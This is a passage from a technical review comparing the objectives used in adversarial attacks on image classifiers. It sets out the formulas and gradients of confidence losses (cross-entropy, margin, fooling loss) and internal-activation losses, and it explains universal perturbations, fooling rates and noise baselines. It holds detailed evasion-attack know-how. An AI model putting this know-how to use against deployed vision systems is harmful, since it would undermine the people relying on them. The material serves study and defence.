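# Objectives for adversarial attacks on deep networks: feature activation versus label confidence

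## What is an adversarial attack, and how is its success counted?

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that causes the model to make an error. In the best-known cases, which involve image recognition, an attacker alters a photograph by adding noise too faint for a person to notice, and the neural network assigns the image to a different class. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies such attacks as "evasion" attacks, which target a trained model while it is in use, whereas poisoning attacks tamper with a model's training. According to NIST, researchers fooled linear spam filters in this way as early as 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found that gradient-based optimisation could do the same to neural networks.

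An attack finds the noise by searching for values that raise or lower a chosen quantity. One family of attacks lowers the network's confidence in the correct or predicted label. Another moves the outputs of internal layers away from their normal values, which may or may not change the label.

### From pixels to a label

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write an image classifier as a chain of functions,

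F = softmax ∘ Fₙ ∘ … ∘ F₁,

in which the output of each layer is the input to the next. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a bias and passes the result through a simple non-linear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Networks for images rely heavily on convolutional layers, whose weights form small filters that slide across the picture.

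Take a colour photograph of a dog, 224 pixels on each side. It enters the network as 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255, one for each pixel and colour channel. Early layers turn these numbers into responses to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine those into responses to larger patterns such as fur or ears. The output of a single unit is its activation, and the activations of a layer together are its features. At the end of the chain stand the logits Z(x), one score per class. Softmax turns them into probabilities:

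F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ).

Suppose the network distinguishes three classes and computes logits of 2.0 for "dog", 1.0 for "wolf" and 0.0 for "cat". The probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted label C(x) is the class with the highest probability, here "dog", and the network's confidence in it is 0.67.

### The perturbation and the attacker

The attacker adds a perturbation δ, an array of the same shape as the image x, and feeds the network x + δ. A limit on the size of δ keeps the change inconspicuous. The usual limit is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, which means that no pixel value may change by more than ε (older papers write ξ). Most work on universal attacks sets ε to 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) chose this value to keep the perturbation much smaller than the images. The largest pixel value in an ImageNet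 photograph averages about 250, so the limit is about 4 per cent of that. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) still used the same limit, which makes results from the intervening years roughly comparable. Other attacks limit the Euclidean length of δ or the number of pixels it changes. Carlini and Wagner built attacks for all three measures, and cautioned that none of them matches human perception perfectly.

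An image-specific perturbation is computed for one image, and each new image needs a new optimisation. A universal perturbation is a single δ meant to change the label of most images, including ones the attacker has never seen, so attacking a new image only requires adding δ to it. This is a much harder task, and universal perturbations are normally allowed to be larger. In one extreme case on ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner made a network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which is a tenth of the usual limit for a universal attack.

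Attackers also differ in their access to the network. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and must either query the network or make the perturbation on a different network, the surrogate, and rely on it transferring to the target. Definitions of both terms vary. NIST reserves "white-box" for attackers with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and calls an attacker who has the parameters but not the data "gray-box". Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, call that attacker white-box, as is common in this literature, but their black-box attacker must lack both the weights and a large training set. They therefore describe the transfer tests of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who used the target networks'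 training data, as only "semi white-box".

The data available to an attack determines which objectives are easy to write down. A data-driven attack optimises δ on real images, usually from the target's training set, while a data-free attack uses only the network. Without a photograph of a dog, there is no prediction of "dog" to undermine, so Mopuri and colleagues attacked internal activations instead. Their method, GD-UAP, optimises δ without images but decides when to stop by testing it on 1,000 images from an unrelated dataset. One variant replaces data during optimisation with a range prior, which is random noise with the mean and spread of real images.

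### Why the attacker optimises a substitute

For a single image and a fixed size limit, the attacker's problem is to

maximise 1[C(x + δ) ≠ C(x)] subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 255]ᵈ,

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, d is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. A universal attack maximises the average of the same quantity over many images with one δ. This is the untargeted form, in which any new label will do. A targeted attack demands a particular class t, so the condition becomes C(x + δ) = t. Carlini and Wagner state the targeted problem the other way round: they fix the label and minimise the size of δ.

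The objective in this problem is a step function. In the example above, suppose a first perturbation moves the three logits to 1.4, 1.3 and 0.3. Confidence in "dog" falls from 0.67 to 0.45, and "wolf" is now at 0.40, but the label is still "dog", so the objective is still zero. If another small perturbation swaps the first two logits, the objective jumps to one. Its gradient is zero on either side of the jump and undefined at the jump, so a gradient-based method cannot use it to choose a perturbation. Averaging over many images does not help, because the average also has zero gradient almost everywhere.

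Attackers therefore replace the label with a smooth quantity that tends to change with it. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) show in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that raising this loss does not guarantee that the label changes. To put their counterexample in numbers, suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes and the attacker can produce either of two outputs. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 0.0011, one other class has 0.0009, and the remaining 998 have 0.001 each. In the second, the correct class has 0.4999 and a wrong class has 0.5001. Only the second is a misclassification, but the cross-entropy is about 6.8 in the first and 0.69 in the second, so an attacker who maximises it picks the first and fails.

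A trained network may seldom offer the attacker such a stark choice. The example shows that success isn't guaranteed, but an attack can still succeed in practice. Robey and colleagues were discussing cross-entropy, but the point applies more strongly to an objective computed from internal activations, because that objective doesn't include a class. The rest of this report covers which substitute objectives attackers choose and how often optimizing them changes the label.

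Some attacks do not use a gradient. In attacks that NIST calls decision-based, the attacker sees only the predicted labels and finds an adversarial example by, for instance, a random walk along the boundary between two classes. These attacks need many queries, although NIST reports that recent methods, including attacks that use confidence scores, typically need fewer than 1,000. In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026) use an evolutionary search to find universal perturbations, and report smaller perturbations and more misclassifications on ImageNet than earlier evolutionary methods. These attacks are exceptions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state the original universal attack in terms of labels, but it uses a substitute for the label. For each image not yet fooled, it adds the smallest step that crosses the class boundary, which it finds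 by treating the network as approximately linear.

### Fooling rate and error rate

The label returns when it is time to evaluate the result. For m test images, the fooling rate of a perturbation is

FR(δ) = (1/m) Σᵢ 1[C(xᵢ + δ) ≠ C(xᵢ)],

the share of images whose predicted label changes. The correct label does not enter into it. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, set out the variants. For transfer, the same formula applies to a network other than the one on which the attacker made δ. For targeted attacks, the rate is the share of images outside class t that the network assigns to t once δ is added.

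Work on image-specific attacks often counts differently. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, who benchmark more than a hundred transfer attacks under a looser limit of 16 out of 255, define the attack success rate as the share of adversarial examples whose predicted label differs from the true one. The two measures agree when the network classifies every test image correctly to begin with. Otherwise they can diverge, as in this invented case of 100 images, 80 of which the network gets right before the attack:

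| Before the attack | Label stays the same | Label changes to a wrong class | Label changes to the right class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (80 images) | 50 | 30 | – |
| Wrong (20 images) | 14 | 4 | 2 |

The label changes on 30 + 4 + 2 images, a fooling rate of 36 per cent. After the attack the network is wrong on 30 + 14 + 4 images, an error rate of 48 per cent. The fooling rate includes two images on which the attack corrected a mistake, while the error rate includes 14 that the network already got wrong and on which the perturbation had no effect. A perturbation of zero would give a fooling rate of 0 per cent and an error rate of 20 per cent. Carlini and Wagner likewise note of their own attacks that if a classifier is right only 80 per cent of the time, an attacker who will accept any wrong label doesn't need to change anything in the other 20 per cent of cases.

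The difference affects published results. In the transfer benchmark, adversarial examples made on a ResNet-50 with a basic iterative attack have a success rate of 17.7 per cent on an ordinary Inception-v3 network and 39.7 per cent on a network trained to resist attacks. Much of the 39.7 per cent probably consists of images that the defended network gets wrong without any perturbation, because such training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, as NIST notes. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that the defence made the network easier to attack.

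Mopuri and colleagues prefer the fooling rate because it measures the change that the perturbation causes, regardless of how good the network is. It also needs no annotated test set. However, it treats all changes alike, so a change from one breed of terrier to another counts as much as a change from terrier to lorry. Measures based on the ranking of the classes are meant to account for this difference.

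### The usual test networks and the noise baseline

The same few networks recur in these experiments. CaffeNet is a close copy of AlexNet, the eight-layer convolutional network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and VGG-F is a fast network of similar depth. VGG-16 and VGG-19 stack 16 and 19 layers of weights in a plain sequence. GoogLeNet runs filters of several sizes side by side in blocks called inception modules. ResNet-152 reaches 152 layers by using shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. Vision transformers, a more recent addition, cut the image into patches and compute each patch's features from a weighted mixture of the others.

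Most of the tests use the ILSVRC contest version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and a validation set of 50,000 photographs. Places-205 contains pictures of scenes in 205 categories, such as kitchens and beaches. CIFAR-10 is much smaller, with images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes.

A fooling rate means little without knowing what undirected noise would achieve. Mopuri and colleagues measured this by drawing each value of δ at random between −10 and 10, with no optimisation at all, for six networks trained on ImageNet:

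| Network | Fooling rate of random noise (%) |
|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 12.90 |
| VGG-F | 12.62 |
| GoogLeNet | 10.29 |
| ResNet-152 | 8.99 |
| VGG-16 | 8.62 |
| VGG-19 | 8.40 |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a similar figure with a different method. They drew random perturbations with a Euclidean length of 2,000, which fooled CaffeNet on 10 per cent of the validation set. For comparison, uniform noise between −10 and 10 on a 224 by 224 colour image has a length of about 2,200. They explain that in a space with so many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the short path to the class boundary, and that for most ImageNet pictures random noise would need a length of around 20,000 to cross it. Noise a tenth as long presumably fools the network only on images that are already unusually close to a boundary.

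The same researchers' universal perturbations, optimised on real images under the limit of 10, changed the label on 77.8 to 93.7 per cent of the validation set, depending on the network. Most other attacks achieve rates between that range and the noise baseline, which differs enough between networks to affect how a rate should be interpreted. A rate of 30 per cent on ResNet-152 is more than three times what noise achieves there, whereas 15 per cent on CaffeNet is close to the noise rate.

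## What do attacks on label confidence optimise?

A confidence objective is a function of the class scores at the end of the network. The attacker picks a class c, either the correct label or the one the network predicts for the clean image, and searches for a perturbation that lowers the network's confidence in it. Researchers have used several formulas for this aim. The choice of formula often makes little difference for a single image, but it matters more when one perturbation has to work on thousands of images, because each formula weights the images differently.

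Below, z₁, z₂, … are the logits for the perturbed image x + δ, and p₁, p₂, … are the corresponding softmax probabilities.

### Five formulas

The most common choice turns the training loss against the network. Training lowers the cross-entropy −log p_c of the correct class, and the attacker raises it. The fast gradient sign method does so in one step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, write it as

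x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ(−log p_c)).

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, keeps only its sign, and moves each pixel by the full ε in that direction. The basic iterative method repeats this with steps of one unit on the 0 to 255 scale and clips the result after each step, so that no pixel changes by more than ε from its original value. PGD is the same procedure, usually started from a random point within ε of the original image.

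*NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha et al., 2017) instead minimises −log(1 − p_c), which it calls the fooling loss. Here 1 − p_c is the total probability that the network gives to all other classes. When this probability is close to 1, the loss is close to zero, and the attacker gains almost nothing by lowering p_c further on that image. Cross-entropy grows without limit as p_c approaches zero, so an attack that maximises it can keep gaining on the same image.

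The margin loss, which goes back to Carlini and Wagner, skips softmax and compares logits. In its untargeted form the attacker lowers

max(z_c − maxᵢ≠c zᵢ, −κ),

the lead of the label over its strongest rival. With logits of (5, 3, 1) the lead is 2. When the lead turns negative, the label has changed, so the margin avoids the mismatch that Robey and colleagues found in cross-entropy. The constant κ sets a floor below which further progress earns nothing. As the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, a κ of zero yields adversarial examples that sit just across the boundary, where any slight further change may restore the old label, and a larger κ buys a safety margin. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, use log-probabilities in place of logits. The result is the same, because softmax divides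 every class by the same sum and that sum cancels: log p_c − log pᵢ = z_c − zᵢ.

An attack can also raise the probability of a wrong class. Kurakin and colleagues take the class that the network considers least likely for the clean image and lower its cross-entropy, −log p_ll, which reduces the total probability of the other classes, including c. When the attack succeeds, the error tends to be gross, such as classifying a dog as a lorry. However, the attack has to move the image further. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) found one-step attacks towards the least likely class much weaker than those towards the "most confusing" wrong class.

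The simplest formula is the label's logit, z_c. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lowers it directly to attack networks that recognise ships and aircraft in satellite images. This formula leaves out the other classes, so the loss can improve without lowering the label's probability. For example, if the logits fall from (5, 3, 1) to (3, 1, −1), the loss improves by 2 but every probability stays the same. Because a logit also has no lower limit, *CD-UAP* (2020), an attack designed to fool a network only on chosen classes, puts a bound on its logit loss.

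### The true label or the predicted one

Any of these formulas except the least-likely loss can use either the true label or the network's own prediction as c. Kurakin and colleagues found a reason to avoid the true label when they trained an Inception-v3 network on its own adversarial examples, a defence known as adversarial training. After training with the fast gradient sign method, the network classified adversarial images more accurately than clean ones. They attributed this to the method's single signed step away from the true label, which changes the image in a simple, predictable way that the network learns to recognise and use to identify the label. They called this label leaking, and found that it disappeared if the attacker used the predicted label or took many small steps.

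Later work suggests that leaking depends on the predictability of a one-step attack at least as much as on the label in its formula. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect without using true labels and attributes it to one-step adversarial training itself. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* also found it in a network trained on least-likely-class examples, and reduced it by starting the attack from a random point.

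For an undefended network, there is a simpler reason to use the predicted label. Suppose the network already misclassifies a photograph of a wolf as a dog. Raising the cross-entropy of "wolf" pushes the image further from a label the network wasn't giving, so the prediction may well stay "dog". Raising the cross-entropy of "dog" instead changes the label, which is what the fooling rate counts. The two choices are the same for images that the network classifies correctly.

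### How strongly each loss acts on the label

To move the pixels, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to δ. The chain rule splits it into two parts:

∇L = Σⱼ (∂L/∂zⱼ) · ∇zⱼ.

The second factor describes how the logits respond to the pixels and is the same for every loss. The losses differ only in the first factor, which follows from the derivative of softmax. As z_c rises, p_c rises at the rate p_c(1 − p_c). For cross-entropy this gives

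∂(−log p_c)/∂z_c = −(1/p_c) · p_c(1 − p_c) = −(1 − p_c),

and for the fooling loss

∂(−log(1 − p_c))/∂z_c = (1/(1 − p_c)) · p_c(1 − p_c) = p_c.

The gradients have different signs because the attacker raises the untargeted cross-entropy loss and lowers the targeted one. Both attacks reduce the logit z_c, with a gradient of size 1 − p_c in the untargeted case and p_c in the targeted case. The margin has a constant slope of 1 in z_c until it reaches its floor.

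With logits of (5, 3, 1), softmax gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The table gives the gradient with respect to the label's logit for this case and for a second case in which one class has a probability close to 1.

| What the attacker does | Force on z_c | At p_c = 0.867 | At p_c = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises cross-entropy, −log p_c | 1 − p_c | 0.133 | 0.001 |
| Lowers the fooling loss, −log(1 − p_c) | p_c | 0.867 | 0.999 |
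| Lowers the margin | 1, then 0 below −κ | 1 | 1 |
| Lowers −log p_ll for the least likely class | p_c | 0.867 | 0.999 |
| Lowers the logit z_c | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cross-entropy therefore has its smallest gradient at the start of the attack, when the network still classifies the image confidently. At p_c = 0.999, the gradient of the fooling loss is 999 times as large.

On a single image, this difference disappears when the attack uses signed steps. Cross-entropy and the fooling loss both depend on p_c alone, so their gradients point in the same direction. For the logits (5, 3, 1), cross-entropy pushes the three logits by −0.133, +0.117 and +0.016, while the fooling loss pushes them by −0.867, +0.763 and +0.103, each 6.5 times as large. The sign function discards the factor of 6.5, so the two attacks change every pixel identically. This no longer holds when confidence is so high that the computer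 rounds p_c to exactly 1, because the term for the label's logit then drops out of the cross-entropy gradient and rescaling cannot restore it.

The other losses do change the direction. The margin loss pushes by (−1, +1, 0), concentrating on the strongest rival. The least-likely loss pushes by (−0.867, −0.117, +0.984), which suppresses the strongest rival along with the label. When these losses beat cross-entropy on a single image under signed steps, the change in direction is the more likely cause.

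The gradient's magnitude matters in attacks that do not reduce it to its sign. Carlini and Wagner minimise the size of δ plus the loss times a fixed weight. Cross-entropy was among the weaker of the seven objectives they compared for targeted attacks. Its gradient averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, a factor of roughly 500,000, so no single weight suited the whole search. The gradient can also become small as an attack succeeds. To raise the probability p_t of a target class t, the attacker lowers −log p_t, whose gradient with respect to that class's logit has size 1 − p_t and so shrinks towards zero as p_t approaches 1. This fits a result in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) that cross-entropy cannot push the logits of an adversarial example past a certain limit, while a logit loss can.

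### One perturbation for a whole batch

A universal attack sums the gradients of many images before each step. Even if the step uses only the sign of that sum, an image with a small gradient has little effect on the step's direction.

In an example batch of two images, the network still labels image A correctly with a confidence of 0.999, but the current perturbation already fools it on image B, where p_c is down to 0.01. With cross-entropy, the forces are 0.001 on A and 0.99 on B, so B counts 990 times as much, although lowering its p_c further gains nothing. With the fooling loss, the forces are 0.999 and 0.01, so A counts about 100 times as much as B. With the margin, the forces are equal until B reaches the floor and stops contributing. Each image's influence on the pixels also depends on how sensitive its logits are, so these ratios are only a guide, but differences this large are hard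 to offset.

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, describe the result as a "winner-takes-all tendency". The images pull the perturbation in different directions, and because cross-entropy has no upper bound, the search may prefer very confident errors on a few images to modest errors on many. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, point to the extreme case, in which a single image with an enormous loss dominates the average. Both groups proposed the same remedy at about the same time, which is to cap the loss of each image:

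min(−log p_c, β).

The loss is flat above the cap, so an image whose loss exceeds the cap stops contributing to the gradient. Shafahi and colleagues found that a cap of β = 9 produced a stronger attack on Inception-v3 than no cap.

The two groups set very different caps. A cap of 9 corresponds to a p_c of about 0.0001. With 1,000 classes, the winning class must have a probability of at least 0.001, so any image at that cap has lost its label. Mummadi and colleagues chose β = −log 0.2, about 1.6, which stops the attacker from pushing confidence below 0.2. The search therefore stops working on images such as B much sooner, since B's loss of 4.6 is above this cap but well below 9. However, an image can reach the lower cap and keep its label if the network spreads the remaining 0.8 thinly over the other classes.

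Capping removes images on which the attack has long since succeeded, but it gives no extra weight to image A, which still has almost no weight compared with any image in the middle of the range. The relative cross-entropy in Weng and colleagues' comparison corrects this by applying softmax to the change in the logits, z(x + δ) − z(x), instead of the logits themselves. At the start of the attack the change is zero for every class, so softmax gives each of 1,000 classes a probability of 0.001 and the force on the label's logit is 0.999, however confident the network was. But this loss still has no upper bound.

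A floor on the margin can serve the same purpose as a cap. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) clamps the margin at −κ to balance the images in a batch. Carlini and Wagner had used the same clamp to keep the perturbation of a single image small. For targeted attacks, the 2020 paper also tests a version that uses the rival classes' logits only as a reference for the clamp, so the gradient raises the target's logit without pushing the rivals' logits down. Both main remedies, capped cross-entropy and a logit loss, were still in use in 2023, when *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* ran its experiments with them.

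Attacks on a single image can have the same issue. Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage of their logit loss over cross-entropy to vanishing gradients. They rescale the gradient at every step and then take its sign, so its overall size should hardly matter. But each step averages the gradients of 25 batches of randomly altered copies of the image, and under cross-entropy the copies that the network still recognises confidently would contribute least. This uneven weighting may explain part of the advantage, alongside the difference in direction.

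### The original universal algorithm

The first universal attack avoids the weighting problem because it has no loss to average. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build the perturbation from one image after another:

1. Start with δ = 0, a set of images (10,000 in their main experiment, ten per class) and a target fooling rate.
2. Take the next image x and check whether δ already changes its label. If it does, skip the image.
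3. If not, find the shortest extra step r, in Euclidean length, that carries x + δ across the nearest class boundary.
4. Add r to δ, then bring the sum back within the size limit. When the limit is 10 per pixel, this means cutting off every value beyond ±10.
5. After each pass through the images, measure the fooling rate on them. Stop if it has reached the target, and otherwise begin another pass.

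The third step relies on DeepFool, an earlier attack on single images by some of the same researchers. DeepFool treats each logit as a linear function of the pixels near the current point. For every rival class k it computes the gap in score, z_c − z_k, and the gradient of z_k − z_c, which describes how quickly a step can close that gap. The distance to the boundary with class k is then approximately

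(z_c − z_k) / ‖∇z_k − ∇z_c‖,

and the attacker moves by that distance along the gradient towards the class for which it is smallest. Suppose that the logits are (5, 3, 1) and the gradients in the denominator have lengths of 0.5 for the second class and 2 for the third. The distances are 2/0.5 = 4 and 4/2 = 2, so DeepFool heads for the third class, although the second has the higher score. A margin loss would have gone for the second.

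This is why the algorithm is not strictly a confidence attack. It uses the class scores only to locate a boundary. An image contributes nothing once its label has changed, while one far from every boundary contributes a long step. In that respect the algorithm resembles the fooling loss more than cross-entropy.

The steps can work against one another. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues consider a linear classifier with two equally common classes. The shortest step out of the first class is exactly opposite to the shortest step out of the second, so no single vector can fool the classifier on more than half of the images. In deep networks with many classes, a single vector can fool the classifier on a larger share. If the directions perpendicular to the boundaries near different images nearly all lie in a space of m dimensions,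 where m is much smaller than the number of pixel values, then a perturbation with a length on the order of √m can change the label of most images when added or subtracted. The researchers consider this only a partial explanation, because they observed a fairly large m in deep networks. They found that curvature provides a stronger explanation. Along certain directions shared by many images, the boundary bends towards the image, so a shorter step is enough to cross it.

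Cancellation also slows the search. *Fast-UAP* (2019) observes that δ grows slowly when successive steps point in different directions, and speeds up its growth by favouring closely aligned steps. Shafahi and colleagues add that the loop over the images is not guaranteed to converge, and that running DeepFool on each image takes a lot of computation. Ten passes over 5,000 images took the original algorithm 9,856 seconds on an Inception-v1 network and 6,076 on VGG-16. Gradient steps on capped cross-entropy took 482 seconds on Inception-v1 and 953 on VGG-16.

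Although the attacker does not choose the new labels, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that GoogLeNet assigned most perturbed images to a few "dominant labels". They suggest that these classes occupy large regions of the space of images, which would make them easy to reach from many starting points.

### NAG and its generator

The original algorithm produces one perturbation per run, and changing the order of the images produces a different one. Five such perturbations for GoogLeNet had normalised inner products of at most 0.1, where 1 would mean identical directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took this as evidence of diversity, though they noted that the patterns look alike. Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues judged that repeated runs of existing methods produce much the same perturbation, and set out to learn a distribution of perturbations. The two views are compatible, because a value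 near 0.1 still indicates shared structure in a space of 150,528 dimensions, where two random directions would typically have an inner product of about 0.003.

NAG is modelled on generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. In NAG, the network under attack replaces the discriminator, and its weights stay fixed. The generator takes ten random numbers between −1 and 1 and passes them through a dense layer and five layers that enlarge the output, producing a perturbation of full image size. A final tanh function limits each value to between −1 and 1, and multiplying by 10 scales it to the permitted range, so no separate clipping is needed.

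For each training step the attacker draws a batch of images and generates as many perturbations. The target network processes three versions of the batch: the clean images, the images with one perturbation each, and the same images with the perturbations shuffled so that every image has a different one. The clean version supplies the predicted labels for the fooling loss. The other two supply the diversity term,

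L_d = −Σₙ d(f(xₙ + δₙ), f(xₙ + δₙ′)),

where δₙ and δₙ′ are the two perturbations that image xₙ received, f is the output of a chosen layer and d is a distance. In the experiments f is the vector of softmax probabilities and d is the cosine distance. The generator minimises the sum of the fooling loss and L_d, with equal weight on each.

Without the second term, the generator could ignore its random input and return one effective perturbation every time. The term rewards perturbations that make the network produce different outputs for the same image, which also discourages dominant labels. It does not compare the perturbations themselves, so they can look alike as long as their effects differ.

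Mopuri and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and used another 1,000 to decide when to stop. Fooling rates levelled off after 60 to 70 passes. With inputs of 50 or 100 random numbers, fooling rates were similar to those with ten, but the outputs looked less varied. The design still needs images, although a later version replaces the photographs with "class impressions", pictures synthesised from the target network.

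### A loss at the output that names no label

NAG uses the cosine to compare two perturbed copies of an image. An attacker can also use it to compare a perturbed image with the clean one, and that alone is enough for an attack. Weng and colleagues trace this loss to Jigsaw-UAP, a universal attack from 2021 that optimises δ on artificial jigsaw patterns. The attacker minimises

cos(z(x), z(x + δ)) = z(x)·z(x + δ) / (‖z(x)‖ ‖z(x + δ)‖),

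the cosine of the angle between the two full vectors of logits. No class has a special role in this formula. It measures how far the pattern of scores has turned, much as an activation objective might do in an earlier layer.

Either the cosine or the label's confidence can fall without the other falling. If a perturbation halves the logits (5, 3, 1) to (2.5, 1.5, 0.5), confidence in the first class falls from 0.867 to 0.665, but the cosine remains 1. If it instead changes the original logits to (5, −3, 1), the cosine drops to 0.49, while confidence rises to 0.98. The attack relies on the logit vector eventually turning far enough to give another class the highest logit.

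Zhang and colleagues offer some support for treating the logits as a set of features. They summed each of 1,000 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and classified the sums with VGG-19. In 445 cases the network gave the sum the label of one of the two pictures, and in 96 per cent of those cases it was the picture whose whole logit vector correlated more strongly with that of the sum. They also found that the logits of an image with a universal perturbation correlate more with those of the perturbation alone than with those of the original image. Universal attacks that optimise a label-based loss therefore normally produce a low cosine between clean and perturbed logits as a by-product, while attacks that use the cosine loss minimise it directly.

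This loss has zero gradient at δ = 0, where the two vectors coincide and their cosine is at its maximum, so the search has to start from a small displacement. Kurakin and colleagues mention an older label-free option with the same problem. It raises the cross-entropy between the full probability distributions for the clean and the perturbed image. *FG-UAP* (2022) keeps the cosine but applies it to the features of the last layer, so the attack targets the network's activations.

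## What do attacks on internal activations optimise?

An activation objective scores a perturbation by its effect on the units of an internal layer. Let a(x) be the list of activations at one layer for input x, and aⱼ(x) the activation of unit j. Most attacks use the activations after the ReLU, which are never negative. Most also apply their loss at several layers, but each formula below is for a single layer.

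The losses differ in how much information the attacker needs. To make activations large, the attacker needs only the network. To move them away from their normal values, the attacker needs a clean image, and to move them towards another class, an image of that class. The most selective losses use the gradient of a class score, so they depend on a label.

### Making activations large

Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, feed the network the perturbation alone and maximise the mean activation,

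(1/n) Σⱼ aⱼ(δ),

where n is the number of units. Their reasoning is that a unit which normally responds to fur should stay near zero on a picture of a lorry. If the perturbation makes it fire on every picture, the next layer receives misleading input, and the errors add up until the network can no longer tell images apart. The search starts from random noise and clips the perturbation to ±10 after each gradient step. The loss has no best value to reach, so the attacker stops when it levels off or when the fooling rate on a small held-out set peaks.

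GD-UAP replaces the mean with the L2 norm,

‖a(δ)‖₂ = √(Σⱼ aⱼ(δ)²).

When Mopuri and colleagues compared the two losses using real images and the same optimiser, the norm had a higher fooling rate than the mean on all three networks they tried: 91.54 against 88.35 per cent on CaffeNet, 77.77 against 72.68 on VGG-16, and 66.68 against 65.43 on ResNet-152. The gradients may explain why. The mean has the same gradient, 1/n, for every active unit, whereas the norm's gradient for unit j is aⱼ/‖a‖₂, so the norm concentrates on units that already respond strongly and may be easier to drive further.

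The input becomes noise plus δ with a range prior, or x + δ with real images. The loss is still the norm of the whole activation vector, without subtracting the activations that the image alone would cause. Weng and colleagues describe a related attack, PD-UA, which tries to maximise the number of active units instead of how strongly they activate. It estimates that number by switching off random parts of the network.

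### Moving activations away from the clean image's

An attacker with a clean image can measure the change directly and maximise

‖a(x + δ) − a(x)‖₂.

Reducing a strong unit's activation to zero increases this loss as much as raising the activation by the same amount. Like the cosine loss on logits, the distance gives no gradient direction to follow at δ = 0, so the attacker has to start with a random perturbation or a different loss.

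Zhou, Hou and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (TAP), add a feature distance to cross-entropy. In a deep network, the gradient of an output loss can become extremely small by the time it reaches the pixels, and a loss at an intermediate layer has a shorter way to travel. They maximise

−log p_c + λ ‖T(a(x)) − T(a(x + δ))‖² + η · (smoothness of δ), with T(a) = sign(a)·|a|^α.

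They scale the activations to between 0 and 1 and set α to 0.5, which means taking their square roots. This gives weak units more influence. If a strong unit rises from 0.81 to 1, the squared difference is 0.036 without the square root and 0.01 with it. If a silent unit rises from 0 to 0.04, the squared difference is 0.0016 without the square root and 0.04 with it, so the silent unit now contributes more than the strong one. The smoothness term favours perturbations in which neighbouring pixels have similar values, because successive convolutions tend to average out fine-grained noise.

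The Intermediate Level Attack also starts from a label-based attack but uses it only to find a direction in which to move the activations. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes the two steps. The attacker first makes an ordinary adversarial example x′ and records how it shifts the activations, a(x′) − a(x). The attacker then searches for a new adversarial example that maximises the dot product of its own shift with the first one, which moves the activations further in the same direction.

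Distance can also grow without the pattern of activations changing, for instance if every activation doubles. *Batchnorm Allows Unsupervised Radial Attacks*, by Ghose, Gupta and colleagues, therefore minimises the cosine between clean and perturbed activations. The attack targets layers that follow batch normalisation, which rescales each unit to a mean of zero and a variance of one. If the activation vectors then all have about the same length, they lie close to a sphere, and only their direction distinguishes them. The attack first shortens the vector for some steps to create an initial displacement, then turns it. Ghose and colleagues argue that maximising the L2 distance from that starting point would turn the vector less. The attack was much weaker on ResNets without batch normalisation, which supports their explanation of why it works.

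### Singular vectors

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, also maximise the change at a hidden layer, but they first simplify the network. For a small δ, a Taylor expansion of each activation gives

aⱼ(x + δ) = aⱼ(x) + Σₖ (∂aⱼ/∂xₖ) δₖ + terms of second order in δ.

The derivatives form the Jacobian matrix J(x), with one row per unit and one column per pixel value. Dropping the second-order terms for all units at once leaves

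a(x + δ) − a(x) ≈ J(x)δ.

In a network built from convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling, this is exact as long as no ReLU switches on or off and no pooling step changes its winner. The attacker's problem is then to

maximise ‖J(x)δ‖_q subject to ‖δ‖_p = L.

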